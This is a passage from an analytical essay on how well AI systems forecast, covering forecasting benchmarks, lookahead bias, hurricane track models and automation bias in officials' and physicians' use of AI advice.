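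The human score in this comparison is shaky. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with systems answering different questions today. On the benchmark's scale, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts the superforecasters' April score on market questions at 80.3. By August it was 75.6, according to *The copier line*, although they had made no new forecasts. Late-resolving questions or a change in the adjustment could explain the fall, but either way the standard that AI has reached is not fixed. The standard also gives the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions as much total weight as their 521 dataset questions, so much of it depends on a small sample.

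Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in finding faults, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters worked under time pressure and individually, though they do best in teams. Some LLMs copied the current market price when the prompt included it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying the market price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but it won't help the health ministry, because nobody runs a market on whether its ambulance contract will fail.

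Metaculus avoids the problem of old human answers by giving people and AI bots the same live questions. From January to April 2026, ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. The bots did not see the Pros' forecasts. The analysts combined each side's answers into a team forecast. In the table, zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the bots did worse.

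| Questions | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20.03 | −1.25 |
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall spring result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' lead could be due to chance. The results by question type are even weaker evidence, since only nine questions were multiple choice. The Pros did better on 64 per cent of all the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. The best bot scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, so an institution would do better to combine a few good systems than to pick one.

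In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among the hundreds of entrants in the forecasting tournament, which is open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict data centres. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

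Luck plays a large part in any one tournament. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a very noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24 per cent of 50-question contests. The human entrants in the Cup were not necessarily the world's best, and the human standard is changing because top forecasters now use AI for research.

But the results from ForecastBench, the Pros' tournament and the Cup agree well enough to support the conclusion that the best AI systems are roughly as good as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. A superforecaster team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. Officials who would never have commissioned a forecast can now get one.

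### Tests on a past the model has read

A ministry that doesn't want to wait years to learn how well a system forecasts inflation can run a backtest, in which the system forecasts past months and the ministry compares the forecasts with what happened. Economists have long tested statistical models this way, by fitting the model only to data from before each forecast. An LLM has usually been trained on text about the whole period, so a backtest may overstate how well it forecasts.

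Suppose a system's Brier score on new questions is 0.20, but it has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 past questions in a test and scores close to zero on those. Its average on the test is then about 0.14. It would appear more accurate than a system that has memorised none of the answers and scores 0.17 on both past and new questions.

Researchers have tried telling a model to forecast past events as if it had no information about the outcomes. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared this method with real forecasts of American inflation. ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past inflation were about as accurate as existing benchmarks, but its forecasts of future inflation proved largely inaccurate and stale once the figures came out. Anyone who had chosen ChatGPT on the basis of the simulated results would have ended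 up with a poor forecaster, though the study tested a general chatbot, not a system built for forecasting like Cassi's.

In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test whether LLMs remember the outcomes they are asked to forecast. In one prompt, they forbid the LLM to use any knowledge of the world after May 2002 except the statistics supplied. They then tell it that today is 15 May 2005, give it American growth, inflation and an interest rate of 3 per cent, and ask for the rate a year later. One model cited the central bank's behaviour in the 1990s and forecast a rise of about two percentage points. The actual rate in May 2006 was 5 per cent. The model's explanation is sensible, but a model that remembered the answer could have written the same one.

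In their first test, they therefore ask the question twice. The second prompt contains the same statistics and the same ban, but moves the date of the forecast far beyond the model's release. A model that obeys the ban uses the same information in both cases, so repeated runs should produce the same spread of answers. If the spreads differ, the likely reason is lookahead bias, meaning that knowledge of what happened later has leaked into the forecast.

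The second test relaxes the ban and lets the model use information from its training up to the date of the earlier forecast. This checks for a subtler problem, context bias. An LLM asked about 2005 can draw on years of speeches, policies and news from the time. When it is asked about next year, it lacks that background for the months since its training. It may therefore forecast the past better than the future, even if it uses no information about the outcomes.

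None of the LLMs tested, including DeepSeek-V3.1, passed either test. A failure isn't conclusive, since a model might reasonably treat the economy of a distant year as working differently even if the statistics are the same. A pass doesn't prove that a model is free of bias either. But the tests are easy to run, and a vendor whose system fails them should have to offer better evidence than a backtest.

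Forecasting startups can replay a past question as often as they like by giving their systems snapshots of old data, according to Hindustan Times. The snapshots keep new articles out of the search results, but they don't remove anything the LLM learned in training, so the method is sound only for events after that training ended.

### Keeping the answer hidden

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, introduced a forecasting model in *BISTRO* (2026). The model uses the same basic design as an LLM but reads economic series instead of text. Given 20 years of monthly inflation figures, it predicts the next 12 months in one step. An economist can add other series, such as oil prices, without building a new model.

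The article compares BISTRO with a simple benchmark, AR(1), in which inflation gradually returns to its average. For example, if average inflation is 2 per cent, the current rate is 5 per cent and 80 per cent of the gap remains after each month, the benchmark predicts 4.4 per cent next month and 3.9 per cent the month after. In June 2021 the benchmark predicted that American inflation would fade, while BISTRO correctly predicted that it would last.

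The surge is a persuasive example, but the article also reports a more careful test on 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24, periods that it lists as left out of the training data. For the United States, BISTRO beat the AR(1) benchmark at every horizon except one month ahead, and its advantage grew at longer horizons. Results were similar in the euro area but mixed in other advanced economies. This test isn't quite the same as live forecasting, because a model tested on 1995 had been trained on data from later decades. AR(1) is also an easy benchmark to beat, and the article recommends BISTRO as a quick baseline for economists to improve on.

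*AI-Powered Forecasting Using Unstructured and Structured Data* (2026), from Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, describes software that measures the tone of some 60,000 company financial statements. To avoid hindsight, the software re-estimated its forecasts each quarter using only earlier data. Its errors for 2016 to 2025 were 14 to 25 per cent smaller than those of a standard benchmark. However, an LLM built the lists of positive and negative phrases, and its choices may reflect training data about later years.

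The cleanest test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after every model in the study was trained. Each LLM predicted which project in every pair would raise more, once in each order (30 × 29 = 870 comparisons). The researchers turned the answers into a ranking, then waited to see how much each project raised.

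The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, and it ordered about 79 per cent of pairs correctly. The human evaluators, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best of them ordered about 60 per cent of pairs correctly. Neither averaging forecasts nor combining people with AI beat the best model alone.

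The study is smaller than its 870 comparisons suggest, because they cover only 30 projects. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true one from about 0.5 to 0.87. The managers all came from an online recruitment service, and only three of the human evaluators were investors. Still, no model could have remembered the results, so the study is good evidence that LLMs can judge unfamiliar ventures. The tournament tested rankings, which are enough for an investor choosing three projects to fund, but it didn't test the probabilities needed to decide whether to fund any at all.

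### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center offers the best public record of an institution using AI forecasts in decisions that affect lives. Every six hours during a storm, its specialists publish an official forecast of the storm's position and wind speed at eight points over the next five days. Local authorities use these forecasts to decide whether to evacuate.

In 2025 the specialists also began to receive forecasts from AI weather models. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* lists Google DeepMind, the American weather agency NOAA and the European weather centre as sources. Both traditional and AI models start from current conditions. Traditional models then solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while AI models apply patterns learned from decades of past weather, which is much faster. Forecasters can therefore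 run many versions of the same storm. If 16 of 64 runs bring hurricane winds to an island, a first estimate of the probability is 0.25.

The specialists issue the official forecast themselves. They compare the AI output with the physics models and with "consensus" forecasts that combine several models, then decide on a track. Because AI and physics models make different kinds of errors, the specialists can also use disagreement between them to judge how uncertain the forecast is.

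After each season, the center scores all forecasts, including its own. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between each storm's predicted and actual positions. The table gives the average error for 2025 in nautical miles, using only cases where every model being compared had a forecast.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
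|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the report also gives each forecast's skill, the percentage by which it reduces the error of a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion. In the Atlantic at 48 hours, the baseline's error was 191 miles and the official forecast's was 49.2 miles. The official forecast's skill was therefore (191 − 49.2) / 191, or 74 per cent, and DeepMind's was 78 per cent.

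Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. The center's figures for 2025 contradict this claim for storm tracks, where DeepMind had the smaller error at most lead times in both oceans. His claim is stronger for wind speed, since the official forecast roughly matched DeepMind in the Atlantic and was better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. The specialists could see DeepMind's forecasts while they worked, so the figures don't show how accurate the official forecast would have been without them.

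They had good reason not to follow the model blindly, because nobody knew for most of 2025 how much weight to give it, as the meteorologist Bryan Norcross points out in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*. Another AI model, the European centre's, predicted tracks better that season than the centre's physics model but had basically no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who trusted it on wind speed because it was good on tracks would have badly underestimated storms.

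DeepMind's hurricane model still outperforms the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. By 6 September 2026, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30 per cent more accurate, according to figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Its forecasters change a track gradually, because a model's sudden shift may reverse six hours later.

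The cost-loss rule helps explain why this can be worthwhile. Suppose a county should evacuate if the chance of a direct hit exceeds 0.1. An erratic model gives successive forecasts of 0.04, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.16, so the county orders an evacuation, cancels it and orders it again. A steadier forecast that rises from 0.08 to 0.14 leads to one order. The simple rule assumes that the county makes one decision and can reverse it without harm, but people who have evacuated and returned may not leave a second time.

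For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had by far the smallest average error, but its predicted track swung back and forth while the official one moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. Even so, 30 per cent is a lot of accuracy to give up for steadiness, and the specialists are probably giving DeepMind too little weight at long range. They could test this by averaging DeepMind's last few forecasts and checking whether the result is both steadier and more accurate than their own.

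### Why hurricanes are an unusually good case

The center issued 240 Atlantic and 298 eastern Pacific forecasts in 2025, and knew within five days how each had turned out. Everybody agrees on what counts as an error, because each forecast can be checked against where the storm actually was. Forecasters have decades of comparable data, a simple baseline and a dozen rival models. They can get a fair idea of how well a new model performs after one season.

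Few other institutions have a record like the one for hurricane forecasts. The British ministry that paid companies to reduce reoffending had to wait two years for its figures and then couldn't attribute them to any one company. A health ministry may renew an ambulance contract only once in five years. Even the hurricane record contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because successive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same error. The five-day comparison for the Atlantic is based on 59 forecasts from fewer than 13 storms.

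The hurricane results therefore don't show that AI forecasts of reoffending or coups will be as reliable. An institution can still use the same method by recording each forecast with its date, scoring it later and comparing it with a simple baseline, but learning which forecasters to trust will take much longer than it does for hurricanes.

### Rare events

Even the hurricane forecasters find unusual events hard to predict. One example is rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Such cases made up about 10 per cent of Atlantic forecasts in 2025, so a forecaster who never predicted one would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The center therefore scores forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the number of occasions when it forecast or observed the event. Six correct warnings, four misses and five false alarms would give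 a score of 6 / 15, or 0.4. On this measure the official forecasts beat the models over 2023–25, although DeepMind's model was available for only the last of those seasons.

The events that governments worry about most have less than a 10 per cent chance of happening. Suppose a system puts the chance of a hospital's power failing in any given week at 1 per cent, when it is really 3 per cent. The ministry watches for 100 weeks and sees no failure. The chance of seeing none is 37 per cent if the weekly figure is 1 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 5 per cent if it is 3 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰). So after almost two years the ministry still can't quite rule out the higher figure. Yet if a backup generator is worth hiring only if the weekly chance is above 2 per cent, the decision depends on which figure is right.

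Tournaments can also reward habits that make forecasts less useful for decisions. *AI forecasting in 2026* finds that successful bots often limit how extreme their forecasts can be, because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. A bot that never goes below 2 per cent loses almost no points on a question whose true probability is 0.1 per cent. But a ministry that pays for protection against any risk above 1 per cent will, if it relies on this bot, pay for protection against every risk the bot forecasts.

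Long-range forecasts are also hard to score because few of their outcomes are known yet. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, so it can't show how well a bot would forecast the demand for ambulances in 2035. Forecasters can also share a mistake that years of good short-term scores don't reveal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from how often something happened in the past, which works badly when the pace is changing.

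### Questions nobody asked

A forecasting system can be accurate on every question it receives and still leave a ministry unprepared. If nobody asks whether an ambulance company's defibrillators will work in freezing weather, the system makes no forecast about them, and its accuracy score doesn't reflect the omission. Good Judgment argues that no benchmark measures how well questions are chosen. It says that in its own trials, AI wrote ambiguous questions and assumed that data existed when it didn't.

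Toby Shevlane, cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, which has worked for the British government, says the most advanced models can formulate their own questions (Hürriyet Daily News, *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*). This is a vendor's claim, but software that turns every complaint and inspection report into a question could plausibly consider far more issues than a committee. Somebody still has to decide which answers are worth a minister's time, and that choice depends on values as well as probabilities.

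### Forecasts about a policy

Officials mostly want to know what will happen if they do something. Answering a question such as "if we renew the contract, will the company miss its target?" requires a conditional forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

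A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead. Suppose renewing a contract makes no difference to performance in any of 100 districts. Half the districts are easy to serve and half are hard, and officials renew more often in the easy ones.

| Districts | Contract renewed: missed target | Not renewed: missed target |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Hard | 6 of 10 | 24 of 40 |
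| All | 14 of 50 (28%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |

Although renewal has no effect on the risk, a system that forecasts a risk of 0.28 if the ministry renews and 0.52 if it doesn't would be perfectly calibrated. An official would naturally conclude from these forecasts that renewal almost halves the risk. The difference between the two forecasts disappears once the question specifies whether the district is easy or hard.

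An AI system can consider many such circumstances at once, which would exhaust a human forecaster, and at least one company is trying this. It works only if the system includes the circumstances that matter, and no published study shows how well it does. The Forecasting Research Institute is exploring the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which a ministry can't do with a real decision. The same caution applies to BISTRO, which can forecast inflation under an assumed path for oil prices but learns only how the two have moved together.

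### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike hurricanes, people and institutions respond to forecasts, and their response can make a forecast wrong. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 0.6 chance that ambulance delays will become dangerous this winter, and the ministry hires extra crews, which cut the chance to 0.2. If the winter passes safely, the forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.36, even though it may have saved lives. An institution that chose forecasters by score alone would drop the ones whose warnings it had acted on.

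Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. If the ministry hires the crews whenever the forecast is above 0.3, the true probability is 0.2 for any forecast above 0.3 and 0.6 for any other forecast. If the ministry responds gradually, a correct forecast can exist. For example, if a forecast of f leads it to hire enough crews to bring the probability down to 0.6 − 0.5f, then 0.4 is correct, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. To find that number, the forecaster has to predict the ministry's reaction as well as the winter.

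A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. If a leaked report gives an ambulance company a 50 per cent chance of bankruptcy, its bank may refuse the loan that would have saved it, which makes the forecast look accurate. Something similar could happen in financial markets. Mantic's customers already use its forecasts when they trade, and a founder of the forecasting company Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate the prediction markets. If other AI systems then copy the market price, as GPT-4.5 did, several forecasts that seem to confirm each other may all come from one source.

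The ministry can reduce the problem by asking for two forecasts, one with the extra crews and one without. Comparing them shows the official what the crews would be expected to achieve, and neither depends on the decision as a single forecast does. But only one of the two winters will happen, so the ministry can score only one of the forecasts. If it has enough crews for only half of the districts that need them, it could assign them by lot among similar districts. It would then see both outcomes in the same winter and could check whether the system had correctly predicted the effect of the crews.

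## How people use machine advice

An accurate summary or forecast improves a decision only if the official gives it the right weight. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, an official might renew an ambulance contract because the system rates the company "low risk", although the inspection report on the desk describes failing brakes. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of ignoring advice that there is good reason to believe, such as dismissing a correct warning of a winter surge because the system was wrong last year. Appropriate reliance means following advice if and only if the available evidence supports it.

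Following well-supported advice that later turns out to be false is not automation bias. Researchers therefore usually plant errors that a competent person could detect, then count how many people detect them. They can't simply ask people how much they rely on a system. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) follows earlier research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Asylum caseworkers who said that summaries had not influenced their decisions were describing their attitude, which may not match their behaviour.

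### More right answers, fewer errors caught

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of reliance. In an invented example, an official classifies 100 complaints about ambulances as urgent or not urgent, first alone and then with a system's advice. The system is right about 80 of them.

| | Official alone is right | Official with advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 complaints where the system is right | 56 | 76 |
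| 20 complaints where the system is wrong | 14 | 6 |
| All 100 complaints | 70 | 82 |

The advice raises the official's overall accuracy from 70 to 82 per cent. But of the 20 complaints that the system gets wrong, the official now gets only 6 right, down from 14 without the advice. A ministry that looks only at overall accuracy won't notice this decline.

Whether this matters depends on which errors do the most harm. Suppose the system tends to fail on unusual and dangerous cases, so a mistake on one of the 20 complaints does three times as much harm as a mistake on one of the 80. If a mistake on one of the 80 counts as one unit of harm, the official's mistakes do 24 + 3 × 6 = 42 units of harm without advice and 4 + 3 × 14 = 46 with it, even though the official makes 12 fewer mistakes with advice.

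A useful pairing of an official and a system should do better than either would alone, which is a stricter test than improving on the official's performance. Researchers call such a result synergy or complementarity. The pair in the table passes narrowly, with 82 against the system's 80.

Let a be the share of cases in which the system is right, f the share of those in which the official is also right after seeing the advice, and c the share of the system's errors that the official catches. Then

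accuracy of the pair = a × f + (1 − a) × c

The pair beats the system alone only if the official catches more errors than they introduce, or (1 − a)c > a(1 − f). In the table, the official catches 6 errors and spoils 4 pieces of good advice. If the vendor improves the system until it is right 90 times out of 100 and the official's habits stay the same (f = 0.95, c = 0.3), the official catches 3 errors and spoils 4.5 pieces of good advice on average. The pair is then right 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the system alone. With these habits, the official makes the pair less accurate than the system alone once the system is right more than about 86 per cent of the time.

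An institution may have good reasons to keep a person in charge of a system that would do better alone. The law may require human oversight, for example, or the accuracy score may leave out something the person can see. But the institution then can't claim that the person is there to make the answers more accurate.

### What experiments found before and after generative AI

In experiments, most pairs of a person and an AI have failed to outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result in standard deviations to compare tasks as different as reading X-rays and spotting fake reviews. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI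 outperformed about 74 per cent of those without. However, the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, where the AI was equally accurate at both.

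| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people's mistakes had nothing to do with the AI's, the person, the AI or both would have been right on about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. The bird-watchers came close to that limit, while the review-readers did worse than if they had accepted every AI suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the formula, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little chance of catching the AI's errors.

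These experiments mostly used older AI systems, each built for one task. The same researchers have since built software that searches for new experiments on generative AI and updates the analysis automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks are different, so it doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI.

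The new analysis also has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the finding about synergy rests on less than a tenth of the data. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some experiments measured speed and others accuracy or creativity, so officials can't use the average to predict results in casework. Still, in two largely separate sets of studies, people with AI usually did better than people without it, but usually worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

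Physicians using an LLM can do much worse than the LLM alone, as a trial published in 2024 shows. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half could use an LLM as well as their usual reference works. They scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the LLM may have gained so little because they relied on it too little. They may also have typed in only part of each case, giving the LLM less information than it had when the researchers tested it alone.

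A person and an LLM sometimes make better decisions together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a 2026 experiment on ordering stock, a conventional optimisation program recommended how much to order. Then either a person decided, an LLM decided, or an LLM revised the recommendation before a person decided. The third arrangement scored 0.534 on the study's scale, about 10 per cent more than the better of the other two. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment covered only three patterns of demand. Working together may help with ordering stock because a bad order soon leads to empty shelves or unsold goods that people can see.

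Officials seldom know exactly how well an AI system will do a given task. An LLM will attempt almost any task, including ones on which nobody has tested it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that this uncertainty makes it harder for a person and an LLM together to do better than the better of the two would alone. An official may know that a system is right 90 per cent of the time, but not whether it is right about a particular complaint, such as one about defibrillators in freezing weather.

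### Deliberately wrong advice

Average results combine cases of good and bad advice, so they can't show what happens when a system fails. A randomised trial in Pakistan tested this between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to the other group.

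In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the whole loss came from those cases, it was an average of about 28 points on each. Participants did not have to consult the advice, and only about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost an average of about 40 points on each flawed case.

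The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that comparison from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice pushed their accuracy significantly below what they achieved unaided. The invented table has the same pattern, with the official's score on the cases the system gets wrong falling from 14 to 6.

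Experience only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

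| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist them, but even they followed them more often than not. Errors may be rarer than 12 in 40 in real use, which means fewer bad decisions but also longer runs of good advice. A system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of getting ten cases in a row right (0.95¹⁰), so an official can easily come to trust it before seeing its first mistake.

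The physicians and radiologists in the medical experiments could see the whole case, but an official who reads only a summary can't. The experiments therefore probably understate the problem when a summary omits something. They may overstate it for other kinds of advice, because real systems don't fail in half of all cases, and officials often have days to decide and colleagues to consult.

People miss errors even when the evidence is on the same screen. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge whether GPT-5 had answered 15 reasoning questions correctly. In seven of the answers, the researchers had reversed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so readers could have caught all seven errors by checking whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning.

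| Length of the answer | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 80% |

People did much worse on the short and long wrong answers than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The apparent advantage of medium length is less certain. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length afterwards instead of writing each one at three lengths. With only seven wrong answers across the three groups, each percentage depends on a few questions, and the medium answers may have contained errors that were easier to spot. The confidence intervals also overlap, at 13 to 42 per cent for short answers and 36 to 71 per cent for medium ones. This evidence doesn't justify a word limit, but it gives institutions reason to doubt that longer explanations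 make errors easier to see.

### Why bad advice sometimes helps

Even a deliberately biased assistant has improved people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and analysed the answers of 991. Participants answered six questions about the following weeks, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often such events usually happen. The control group had a weaker chatbot instructed not to make forecasts.

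The average error was 24 per cent smaller with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28 per cent smaller with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. That difference also depended on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, on which the good assistant gave poor advice. Without that question, the reductions were 41 per cent for the good assistant and 29 per cent for the biased one.

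People can't simply have copied the biased assistant. When the researchers asked it directly about arrivals by sea, its figure was 471 per cent too high, yet the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group. They may have seen that the figure was absurd, or the assistant may have given them a different one in conversation.

In a 2023 experiment by the consultancy BCG, participants used GPT-4 to solve a business problem that was beyond its competence at the time, and many took its misleading answer at face value. The GPT-4 users did 23 per cent worse than people who worked without it, according to BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI*. But GPT-4 improved the work of about 90 per cent of participants who used it to come up with creative ideas.

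Part of the difference is probably due to what people knew without the AI. Few people recruited online know roughly how many commercial flights operate worldwide on a given day, so a model's rough figure is likely to improve on their guess. People who could have solved the business problem themselves had more to lose by following a wrong answer. This is also why the physicians given flawed advice did so badly.

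The form of the answer also matters, because people can combine a numerical forecast with their own estimate. Suppose an official expects the ambulance service to receive 1,600 calls next week, the system forecasts 800, and the actual number turns out to be 1,000. If the official averages the two forecasts, the estimate becomes 1,200 and the error falls from 600 to 200. Even a poor forecast can help in this way if it errs in the opposite direction or is closer to the truth than the official's own. An official deciding whether to renew a contract can't average yes and no, so wrong advice either changes the decision or has no effect.

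The main result from Schoenegger and colleagues concerns how much a forecasting assistant improved people's forecasts compared with weaker help, not whether those people forecast better than the assistant alone. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as experts, and an official who adjusts an AI forecast may well make it worse. When Csaszar and colleagues combined managers' rankings of Kickstarter projects with an AI model's, the combined ranking was no better than the model's alone. An official should therefore adjust a good forecast only for a specific reason, such as knowing about a strike that the system hasn't taken into account.

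### Targets, blame and lost practice

Experiments usually last an hour or two, and participants lose nothing if they disagree with the machine. Officials work for years at a time, with targets to meet and managers who can blame them. Hill cites research on how time pressure, accountability and handing work to AI can change the way people exercise and develop judgement, but his article is theoretical and doesn't measure these effects.

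A time target can leave people too little time to check a system's output. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours a day for 12 cases, or 35 minutes each. Reading the summary takes 5 minutes and writing the decision takes 20, which leaves 10 for checking the summary against the record. If a manager raises the target to 16 cases, each gets about 26 minutes, which leaves about one for checking. The caseworker may be as sceptical of the system as before but no longer has time to act on that doubt. Even with more than 12 minutes for each case, many of the physicians in Pakistan missed the errors.

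Fear of blame can lead officials to follow advice they believe is wrong. Many agencies use risk scores, which rate, for example, how likely an ambulance company is to breach safety rules. Officials can override a score, but the override stays on file. Suppose an official would receive 10 units of blame for overriding a correct score but only 2 for following a wrong one, because everybody else trusted it too. If the official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the score is wrong, the expected blame is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for overriding it and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for following it. An official who wants to minimise blame will therefore follow the score, and would override it only when at least 83 per cent sure that it is wrong (10 / 12).

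Officials who fear blame for overriding a system can have a better record on their overrides while their agency makes more mistakes. Suppose that a system scores 1,000 companies and gets 850 right. Officials who feel free to disagree override 100 scores and are right 70 times, which raises the number of correct decisions to 850 + 70 − 30 = 890. Officials who fear blame override only 20 and are right 19 times, which gives 850 + 19 − 1 = 868. The cautious officials are right in 95 per cent of their overrides, compared with 70 per cent for the others, but the agency makes 22 more mistakes. A manager who wants accurate decisions should count the system's errors that officials failed to catch as well as the overrides that went wrong.

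Those errors can be hard to find. If an official inspects a company scored as safe, the inspection shows whether the official or the score was right. But nobody may ever know if the official skips a company scored as dangerous. An agency can find out only by inspecting some of the skipped companies anyway, preferably a random sample.

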